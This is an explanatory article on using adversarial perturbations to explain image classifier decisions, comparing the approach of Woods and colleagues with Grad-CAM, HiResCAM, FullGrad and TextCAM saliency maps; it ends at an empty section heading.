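# Adversarial examples as explanations of image classifiers, compared with Grad-CAM and other saliency maps

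## What can an explanation of an image classifier's decision tell us?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "tow truck". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from labelled photographs rather than set by rules a programmer wrote. A network can be accurate without its users knowing why it gave a particular answer.

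Since 2013, researchers have built methods that explain individual decisions with pictures. The best-known kind of picture is the saliency map, a heat map over the image that shows how much each region or pixel mattered to the output. Grad-CAM is a popular method that builds this map from a late layer of the network. An alternative approach changes the image itself, within a set limit, to raise or lower the score of a chosen label, and treats the change as a picture of what the network responds to. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) named this approach the adversarial explanation in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*.

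### From pixels to scores

An image classifier takes a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a difference of 1 in the file is about 0.004 on Carlini and Wagner's scale.

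From this list the network computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A last step, softmax, turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax can turn modest changes in the logits into large changes in probability. Woods and colleagues give an example using the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge, a standard contest in labelling photographs. If one logit is 10 and the other 999 are 0, the favoured class has a probability of 95.7%. Lowering its logit to 3.8 reduces that probability to 4.3%. If another logit also rises to 6.2, its class becomes the top prediction, with a probability of 32.1%.

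The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that value increased slightly and all the others stayed the same. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list by back-propagation, which is also used in training.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list into an early saliency map. They start with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, so the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum overall, but very close to a given image it behaves roughly like one, with the gradient at that image as the weights. The map shows the largest absolute slope among the three colours at each pixel. They used logits rather than probabilities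 because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Bright pixels on such a map are those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". As one would expect, they often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, with a network that had learned from image labels only. Because a map may catch only the most distinctive part of an object, they used colour-based segmentation to spread the marked area over the rest. Their method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from marked object positions.

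### Where the evidence lay, and what would change the answer

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a classifier's decision, but not what about those parts mattered. A bright patch over a dog's head could equally reflect the ears, the fur or the collar. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) applied this idea to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their standard example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have approved it had the income been £45,000. This information is useful to the applicant even though it doesn't reveal how the model works internally.

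One way to explain an image classifier's decision is with a counterfactual image, an altered version of the photograph that the classifier would label differently. This kind of explanation is contrastive because it always compares one label with another. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" They point out that users often want the comparison, while most saliency methods address the first question. Some newer saliency methods make contrastive maps, but these still mark places in the image without showing what a Shih-tzu would need to have there.

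Finding a counterfactual image is an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$, a distance $d$ and a desired label $y'$, one looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

that is, the nearest image that gets the other label. Researchers had been solving this problem for years before anyone proposed it as a way to explain things.

### The adversarial example

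In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image and network they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified unrelated photographs as ostriches after changes that left them looking the same as the originals. Szegedy and colleagues called such images adversarial examples and described them as blind spots. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still begins with a picture of a panda that the network mislabels after a small, well-crafted change.

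An adversarial perturbation fools a classifier because of its direction rather than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial perturbations roughly one-sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. The direction of these perturbations comes from the network, so they might carry information about it.

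In form, then, an adversarial example answers the counterfactual question. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call generating adversarial examples and generating counterfactual explanations formally equivalent, and ask why the explanations enlighten people while the adversarial examples baffle them. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, reports that Wachter and colleagues had already described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". They attributed the difference to the distance measures used in work on attacks, which favour tiny changes to a great many pixels, and to the resulting images, which would not occur in the real world.

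Browne and Swift accept neither reason. Other researchers had fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is as sparse and visible as a change can be but still explains nothing. Adversarial images also still work after being printed and photographed, so it is hard to call them impossible. Their own answer is that the inputs differ in meaning. An applicant understands the columns on a loan form, such as income, but no single pixel value in a photograph means anything to anyone.

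Freiesleben objects that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier, for example, would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as the nearest image to a given 3 that it labels 9. A lesser difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual must be the nearest such image, whereas an adversarial example can be farther away. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds coincide, and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can lie.

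Browne and Swift seem right about single pixels, but pixels in combination can form a stripe or a beak, which people recognise easily. Freiesleben cites image counterfactuals that appear to make sense without relying on a list of named concepts. So the dispute is about whether the changes a given network yields form patterns that a person recognises, which one can check.

### How large a perturbation is

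An adversarial perturbation is the change $\delta = x' - x$ that turns an image $x$ into an adversarial example $x'$. A targeted perturbation is designed to make the network output one chosen label, such as "ostrich". An untargeted perturbation is easier to find because any incorrect label is enough.

Carlini and Wagner define the usual measures of a change's size. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 0.01 allows all 150,528 values to change by up to 0.01 each. They add that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

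L2 sizes grow with the number of pixels, which makes them awkward to compare between images of different dimensions. Woods and colleagues use the root-mean-square size, or RMSE, which is the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of values $n$:

$$\text{RMSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An RMSE of 0 means no change, and an RMSE of 1 means every pixel changes from black to white. The table converts three RMSE values to grey levels and L2 sizes by arithmetic.

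| RMSE | Grey levels out of 255 | L2 size at 224 × 224 × 3 | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0065 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Average for 64 adversarial examples on AlexNet (Szegedy and colleagues) |
| 0.013 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Generally indistinguishable from the original (Woods and colleagues) |
| 0.075 | 19 | 29 | A budget for adversarial explanations (Woods and colleagues) |

Nineteen grey levels is an average, and a perturbation may be uneven. If all of it falls on a tenth of the values, each of those changes by about 60 levels, which anyone would notice.

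A change of one or two grey levels can overturn a confident answer because its small effects add up across the whole image. Near the image, the change in a score is about $w^\top \delta$, the sum of each input value's slope times the change in that value. For a fixed L2 size, this sum is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient $w$. Each term is then tiny, but all 150,528 of them add in the same direction. Woods and colleagues measured the effect on an ordinary 18-layer network. The slopes of a logit averaged 0.051 in absolute size, and their attacks typically changed each value by 0.0033, less than one grey level. Over all the input values, changes of that size could shift the true and false classes by a combined total of up to 50.7 logits. The measured shift averaged 26.1, which is ample given how steep softmax is. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports the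 same weakness in linear classifiers.

The same reasoning connects perturbations to saliency maps. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, note that most modern networks are piecewise linear. If the original and altered images lie on the same linear piece, the smallest L2 perturbation is a rescaled gradient. It differs from a gradient map only once the search leaves that piece and the network's nonlinearity affects the result.

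### Masking methods, which share the name

Researchers also use "perturbation-based" for methods that hide parts of the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the classifier's output changes. LIME divides the image into patches of neighbouring pixels, hides various combinations of patches, and fits a linear model to the resulting scores to find which patches mattered most. RISE does something similar with many random masks.

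All of these methods produce saliency maps, which show where in an image the classifier's evidence lies. With a mask, the researcher chooses the change beforehand, such as a grey square, and measures its effect on the score. An adversarial search works in the opposite direction. The researcher chooses the effect and uses the gradient to find a change that produces it, which can add things to the image as well as remove them. Extremal perturbation, which Elliott and colleagues list with the masking methods, falls between the two. It optimises the shape of the mask for the greatest effect, but the mask can still only hide parts of the image.

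### Training a network to withstand perturbations

The usual defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $D$ for the source of labelled images, and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the network does badly on the correct label $y$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those with an L-infinity size below some limit. The inner maximum finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the average loss low under these perturbations. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

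In practice, the inner search uses projected gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the image back into the allowed set if it has left it. Training of this kind protects only against perturbations in $S$, and even that protection is far from complete. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

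### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about how the network made its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. The same distinction applies to image classifiers. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans and then writes a sentence to explain each decision of another model. If it were attached to a bird classifier, it might write "because of the red beak" under every cardinal, and people would find this convincing whether or not the beak affected the score.

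One can measure plausibility by asking people, but *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that the answer depends on who they are and what they already believe. Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no independent record of the model's reasons to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as an open problem, with researchers relying on proxies that each have their own assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. A common proxy for saliency maps is to hide the pixels that the map marks and measure how far the class score falls.

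An advantage of adversarial examples is that anyone can test them on the network itself, without a proxy, by feeding in the altered image and checking that the score changes. This shows that the change is enough to alter the answer, but not that the network relied on the same features when it labelled the original photograph. If a person then calls the altered pixels whiskers, the explanation includes a human interpretation, which may be plausible without being faithful to the network.

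## How does Grad-CAM make its heat map, and what does the map leave out?

Like the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, Grad-CAM uses the slopes of a class's logit, but it takes them at a late layer of the network rather than at the pixels. Pixel-level maps show fine detail but change little from one class to another. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one popular pixel-level method gave nearly the same map for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted a map that would mark the cat for one label and the dog for the other, and that would work on existing networks without retraining.

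### From a class score to a heat map

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each channel of a layer produces one feature map, a grid that records how strongly the channel responds at each position. In later layers, channels respond to more complex patterns, and the grids are usually smaller. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to patterns such as object parts and its grids preserve position, which fully connected layers lose. The maps located the cat less and less well as they moved to earlier layers.

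The user picks a class $c$, which need not be the network's own answer, and runs the image through the network to get the logit $y^c$. A backward pass then gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every activation $A^k_{ij}$, where $k$ is the channel and $i,j$ the position in the grid. Averaging this gradient over all $Z$ positions gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

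A positive weight means that a stronger response in that channel would, on average, raise the score of the class. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative totals set to zero by the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(0, v)$:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The last step enlarges this small grid to the size of the photograph, blending neighbouring cells so it looks smooth, and rescales the values to between 0 and 1.

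Suppose a layer has only two channels, each with a 2 × 2 feature map. The first has an activation of 2 at the top left and a weight of 0.5. The second has an activation of 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.2. All other activations are 0. Then

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.6\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

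The finished map marks the top left quarter of the photograph and leaves the rest blank.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they kept these values and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, the error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

### What the map leaves out

For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, the last feature maps of many networks measure only 7 × 7. A Grad-CAM map then has 49 values, each stretched over 32 × 32 pixels. A full perturbation of the same photograph has 150,528 values, or 3,072 for each value in the map. VGG-16, an older 16-layer network that Selvaraju and colleagues used for much of their work, has a finer 14 × 14 grid. Even so, when they used its maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles, and they suggest that the grid was too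 coarse for such thin shapes.

Smoothing hides the grid's coarseness but adds no information. Enlarging the grid also assumes that each cell depends only on the pixels beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026) dispute this assumption for deep networks in *FAME*.

Grad-CAM adds the channels into one number per cell, so its map can't separate texture from colour or shape, even on a finer grid. Some channels may respond to stripes and others to a colour or a curved edge. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, the last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, so Grad-CAM reduces 100,352 activations to 49 numbers.

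The heat map also doesn't show whether pixels should become lighter, darker or redder to raise the class score. Grad-CAM computes the gradient only as far back as the feature maps, so a bright cell means that the activations there support the class, given the averaged weights. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore read the map too literally when they describe the positive cells as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the score.

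The ReLU step removes the evidence against the class, but a second map can recover some of it. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient and repeat the calculation, which in the 2 × 2 example gives 0.6 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what lies in the marked region should make the network more confident in the class. The heat map doesn't show the altered photograph, so the user has to imagine it.

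Rescaling also hides the map's original strength. The brightest cell always gets the value 1, so a map for a class with almost no support can look as vivid as the map for the winning class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the cat and dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the Grad-CAM map for the dog still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It helps a user find the dog, but the map alone doesn't show that the network had almost ruled out a boxer.

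### HiResCAM and the averaging step

Some of these losses are inherent in any heat map, but the averaging of gradients is a choice, and it can put the heat in the wrong place. A channel may support the class in one part of the image and count against it in another. Grad-CAM gives that channel the same weight everywhere. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

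$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. As in Grad-CAM, negative totals then go to zero for display.

In the 2 × 2 example, HiResCAM can mark a different cell from Grad-CAM, which marks only the top left. The first channel's weight of 0.5 could be the average of gradients of −1 at the top left and 1 in the other three cells. The second channel's weight of −0.2 could be the average of 0.4 at the bottom right and −0.4 in the other three. HiResCAM then gives 2 × (−1) = −2 at the top left and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 at the bottom right. Setting the negative value to zero leaves only the bottom right marked.

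HiResCAM is the correct one here if a single linear layer turns the feature maps into logits. In that case the logit is

$$y^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^{k}_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b$$

and the gradient for each activation is just its weight $w^k_{ij}$. Each cell of the HiResCAM map, before the cut at zero, is therefore exactly what that cell added to the logit. The two cells in the example add up to −0.8, which is the logit apart from the constant $b$. Grad-CAM's cells add up to 0.4, which corresponds to nothing the network computed.

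Many networks, however, average each feature map down to a single number before the linear layer, and for these the two methods give the same map. The logit is then

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\right) + b$$

so the gradient with respect to any activation in channel $k$ is $w_k/Z$, whatever its position. Averaging $Z$ equal numbers changes nothing, and both methods arrive at $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k$. Apart from the constant $1/Z$, which disappears in the rescaling, this is also the map of class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises.

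Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks that end this way. In an ImageNet comparison by Zhang and Günther, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM scored the same to within rounding error. So anyone using Grad-CAM on the last layer of a standard ResNet already has HiResCAM's guarantee. The choice between the two methods matters for networks that keep the positions separate until the linear layer, as many face recognition networks do. For networks with several fully connected layers at the end, such as VGG-16, neither method has a guarantee.

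Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step for HiResCAM and Grad-CAM to produce different maps. They report that the distance between HiResCAM's map and the locations the network used was zero for all 20 object classes, while Grad-CAM's distance was never zero. HiResCAM's zero follows from their proof and is not a separate finding, because they compute the true locations with the same product as HiResCAM. In their medical examples, for two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart for the same network and scan. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) also attributes such errors to gradient averaging.

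Grad-CAM's map often looks better than the more accurate one. Draelos and Carin showed crowdsourcing workers 250 pairs of maps without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects overall. These are advantages for finding objects, but if a network recognised a train by its tracks, a faithful map should mark the tracks.

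HiResCAM keeps the sign and size of the gradient at each cell, but it uses the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM. Its guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, so the user still has to assume that each cell represents the pixels in the matching part of the image.

### Adding detail from other layers

In the original paper, Selvaraju and colleagues also introduced Guided Grad-CAM to address the coarse grid. It multiplies the enlarged heat map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. This older method computes the gradient back to the pixels but, at each ReLU, passes on only positive gradients at units with positive activations. The product for "tiger cat" shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog.

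The stripes in the Guided Grad-CAM image come from guided backpropagation, which gave nearly the same picture for the cat and the dog, so they do not establish that the network recognised the cat by its stripes. Grad-CAM contributes only the choice of region. Guided Grad-CAM may therefore show whatever fine structure lies inside that region, whether or not it affected the score for "tiger cat". Draelos and Carin cite earlier work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that Guided Grad-CAM can look convincing even for a network with random weights.

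FullGrad takes its extra detail from every convolutional layer. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, begin with a gap in ordinary gradient maps. Each unit in a network adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted inputs, and these constants contribute to the score without appearing in the gradient at the pixels. They illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the slope is 0, so a gradient map would give the input no credit and leave the output unexplained. For networks built from ReLU units, they prove that

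$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}$$

where the $b_i$ are the biases. The first term divides part of the score among the pixels, and the second divides the rest among the units inside the network. In a convolutional layer the bias terms form grids, just as activations do, so one can display them as maps.

FullGrad takes the absolute values of all these grids and the pixel term, rescales each grid to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to image size, and then adds the grids and the pixel term together to make its map. Grad-CAM marks broad regions with no clear edges, whereas pixel-gradient maps mostly trace outlines. FullGrad's maps fill in the object and stay within its boundary.

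*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, states that FullGrad's values add up to the score. This is true of the terms in FullGrad's equation, but not of the values in its map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the practical version leaves out the biases of fully connected layers and adds the enlargement step. Rescaling each grid separately also lets a channel that contributes very little count as much as one that contributes a lot.

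Taking absolute values merges evidence for the class with evidence against it. This matters for tasks that depend on the sign, such as when Srinivas and Fleuret tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing the pixels that a map picked out. On that task, a version of FullGrad without absolute values did better than standard FullGrad and every other method they tried. On their main tests with photographs, however, keeping the signs made the results worse. They conclude that the right processing depends on the task. They also prove that no saliency map can in general satisfy two reasonable demands at once: that the map stay the same wherever the network behaves as the same linear function, and that one can recover the score from the map and the image. A linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, which is one more number than a map with $D$ values can hold.

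Researchers have proposed many other variants. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, describe Grad-CAM as a standard baseline whose averaging gives coarse maps that miss small or faint features. They review variants that try to fix this, including Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by masking the image with it and measuring the class score, and Layer-CAM, which combines several layers. Their method adjusts its settings to each image. These changes can make a map sharper or more stable, but each map still has one brightness value per location.

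### Adding words with TextCAM

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few words to the heat map. It first identifies what each channel responds to by running the training images through the network and collecting those with the highest and lowest average activation in that channel. It then passes both groups through CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, and uses the direction that best separates the groups to represent the channel's meaning.

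The method explains an image by multiplying each channel's direction by the channel's average activation and Grad-CAM weight, then adding the results into a single vector. An optimiser then searches a prepared vocabulary for a small set of words whose combined CLIP vectors are close to that vector, with a penalty for near-synonyms. For a photograph of an egret, the words included "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked". The method can also divide the channels among the chosen words and draw a separate heat map for each word.

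Zhao and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes of red and blue cubes and balls. They trained two classifiers on top of the same fixed network, one for shape and one for colour. On a picture of a blue cube, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were almost identical because both marked the cube. TextCAM gave "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. For each classifier, it chose the correct word on all 100 test images, though from a list of only six words.

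In another experiment, they trained a shape classifier on images where colour strongly predicted shape, with 90% of the cubes blue, for example. They used a separate linear classifier to find the channels most useful for telling colours apart, and switched off 175 of the 2,048 channels. On test images with balanced colours, accuracy at naming shapes rose from 75.7% to 84.3%. The words from TextCAM shifted from colours towards shapes, but the Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, so a user comparing the maps before and after would have missed the change in the evidence the network used.

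TextCAM restores some of the information about colour, texture and shape that the sum over channels removes. But its words also depend on the vocabulary and on how CLIP represents the images, and neither is part of the network under study. If the images that activate a channel most strongly all show feathers and water, the method could name either one. "Long-necked" is a plausible description of an egret whatever the network used, so its appearance doesn't prove that neck length affected the score.

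### When location is enough

Grad-CAM remains useful because it takes little compute, works on almost any convolutional network and separates classes within one photograph. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas covering the image patch by patch needs a new forward pass for every patch. Selvaraju and colleagues used it to find a bias in a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training photographs came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping its size the same, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%, and in their examples the maps shifted to white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

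The heat map could expose this problem because a face and a stethoscope are in different parts of the picture. A cube's colour and shape are in the same place, so a heat map can't show which of them the classifier used.

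## How does an attack become an explanation, and how is it read?

An altered photograph can show whether a classifier relies on colour or shape, even when both are in the same place. Changing a photograph of a cube to raise the classifier's score should deepen the colour if the classifier recognises the cube by colour, or sharpen the corners if it goes by shape. Woods and colleagues start with an attack algorithm that already searches for such changes and replace its stopping rule.

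Adversarial explanations build on a finding in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) that robust networks learn representations closer to human perception than ordinary networks do. Searching for a large perturbation of an image on a robust network produces features that people recognise, while the same search on an ordinary network produces something like static.

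### The attack

The attack looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the network mislabel an image $x$ whose correct class is $t$. It starts with no change and repeats the same cycle 450 times. In each cycle it adds $\delta$ to the image, clips any pixel value that falls outside the valid range, and runs the network to get the softmax probabilities $s$. A goal function then checks whether the attack has succeeded:

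$$g_{\text{adv}}(s,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t - \max_{j \neq t} s_j < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value is 1 as soon as any other class has a higher probability than the correct one. Until then, the algorithm takes steps that lower $s_t$. After a success, it saves the perturbation if it is the smallest successful one so far, and then shrinks it. Apart from momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the two updates are

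$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \lambda\eta\,\frac{\nabla s_t}{\|\nabla s_t\|} \quad \text{if } g = 0, \qquad\qquad \delta \leftarrow (1 - 2\lambda)\,\delta \quad \text{if } g = 1$$

With the published settings, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.55$, each attacking step has an L2 length of 0.0055 and each shrinking step removes 2% of the perturbation. Shrinking eventually restores the correct label, and the attacking steps resume. The perturbation crosses the decision boundary many times, and the attacking steps gradually turn it towards directions that lower the score with less change.

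Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack optimized for a wrong label and a small perturbation at the same time. Woods and colleagues found that alternating between the two aims balanced them automatically and gave smaller perturbations.

The fixed step length matters because the gradient of a probability can almost vanish. For a class $c$ with logit $y_c$, this gradient is

$$\nabla s_c = s_c\Big(\nabla y_c - \sum_j s_j \nabla y_j\Big)$$

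If "horse" has a probability of 0.0001, the factor $s_c$ makes the whole gradient tiny, although its direction is still useful. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length removes that factor. Because of the part in brackets, a step towards "horse" raises the horse logit and also lowers the logits of the most likely other classes. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for their saliency maps to avoid this mixture. With probabilities, some of the visible change may remove features of another class without adding any of the chosen class.

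### A fixed size in place of a new label

To make an explanation, the user picks a class $c$ and a size $\rho$, measured as an RMSE. The goal function becomes

$$g_{\text{explain}+}(\delta;\rho) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|\delta\| > \rho \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The network's label no longer appears in it. While the perturbation is within the budget, the algorithm takes steps that raise $s_c$. Once the size exceeds $\rho$, it shrinks the perturbation, and then goes back to raising $s_c$. The size hovers around $\rho$ while the pattern keeps changing, as the search gives up changes that do little for the class and spends the budget on others. The outcome approximates

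$$\arg\max_{\delta} \; s_c(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{RMSE}(\delta) \le \rho$$

This is a positive explanation. A negative explanation, which uses $g_{\text{explain}-}$, has the same size limit but lowers $s_c$. For "cat", the positive explanation shows what would make the picture look more like a cat to this network, and the negative one shows what would make it look less like one.

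Woods and colleagues gave up stopping at the decision boundary because the boundary was often too close to the photograph for the change to show anything recognisable. Its distance also depends on which class comes second. Networks easily confuse "automobile" with "truck", so a small change can turn one into the other, however well the network tells both from birds and frogs. To measure that wider knowledge, they use another goal function, which is reached when the correct class falls below the probability of a random guess among $V$ classes:

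$$g_{\text{btr}}(s,t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t < 1/V \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A boundary rule would also give no positive explanation of the network's own answer, because the photograph is already on that side of the boundary. If the size of the change is fixed instead, the user can raise the winning class, the runner-up and a class with almost no support, and compare the final probabilities, because each change has the same RMSE.

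The drawback is that an adversarial explanation may change the image far more than is needed to change the network's answer, because it shows the strongest "truck" that the budget allows. A counterfactual, by contrast, would be the nearest image with a different label. The user also has to choose the budget. Woods and colleagues used 0.075 for the sandwich described below, and 0.1 or 0.15 for several sets of explanations on CIFAR-10.

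### What repeated steps add to a single gradient

On a linear stretch of the network, a single rescaled gradient already gives the best L2 perturbation. Repeated steps matter when the slopes change along the way. Take a score that depends on two input values, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0:

$$S = a + 4\max(0,\; a + b - 0.5)$$

At the original input the second term is inactive, so the slope is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. With the L2 norm of the change limited to 1, a single rescaled gradient step changes only $a$ and reaches a score of 3. A repeated search also begins by increasing $a$, but once $a$ passes 0.5 the second term becomes active and the slopes become 5 and 4. The search ends near $a = 0.78$ and $b = 0.62$, with a score of 4.4. A gradient map of the original input would give $b$ no importance. A network could behave like this if, for instance, a channel for striped fur responded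 only where something shaped like a body was already present.

The gradients of real networks do seem to change over the range of an adversarial explanation. If the search followed a fixed gradient, doubling $\rho$ would give the same pattern at twice the contrast, and the negative explanation would be the exact reverse of the positive one. Woods and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0 to 0.2 for a CIFAR-10 image and saw new features appear at different values of $\rho$. Clipping may account for some of this, since a white pixel can't become lighter, but it is unlikely to produce a new feature.

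The attack above also needs hundreds of passes through the network, far more than Grad-CAM. In *Controllably Sparse Perturbations of Robust Classifiers for Explaining Predictions*, Roberts and Tsiligkaridis (2021) used a different search with 30 steps and made each picture in under a second. Any such search follows local slopes, so it may miss a better perturbation elsewhere within the budget.

### A sandwich as a donut and as a horse

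Woods and colleagues demonstrate the method on a photograph of a sandwich, with $\rho = 0.075$. The table gives their descriptions of the five altered images.

| Class | Raising its probability | Lowering its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | Adds a hole, in line with a wrinkle in the bun | Removes the round shape |
| Sandwich | Exposes a filling of peppers or tomatoes, with the beginnings of lettuce | Evens out the texture of the bun and rounds the overall shape further |
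| Horse | Adds legs and turns a textured area at the upper left into a saddle | Not shown |

One donut image gains a hole and the other loses its roundness, so the pair gives two candidate features, whereas a gradient would have given one pattern and its negative. The sandwich images suggest that a visible filling and a textured bun count for "sandwich", while a smooth round outline counts against it.

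The horse is a useful control because the sandwich clearly doesn't resemble one, yet at this size the search can still add legs. A feature in an adversarial explanation is therefore something the network responds to, but it doesn't show that the original photograph nearly had that feature. The search did use details already in the photograph, placing the hole on an existing wrinkle and the saddle on an existing patch of texture.

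### Trucks, cats and dogs

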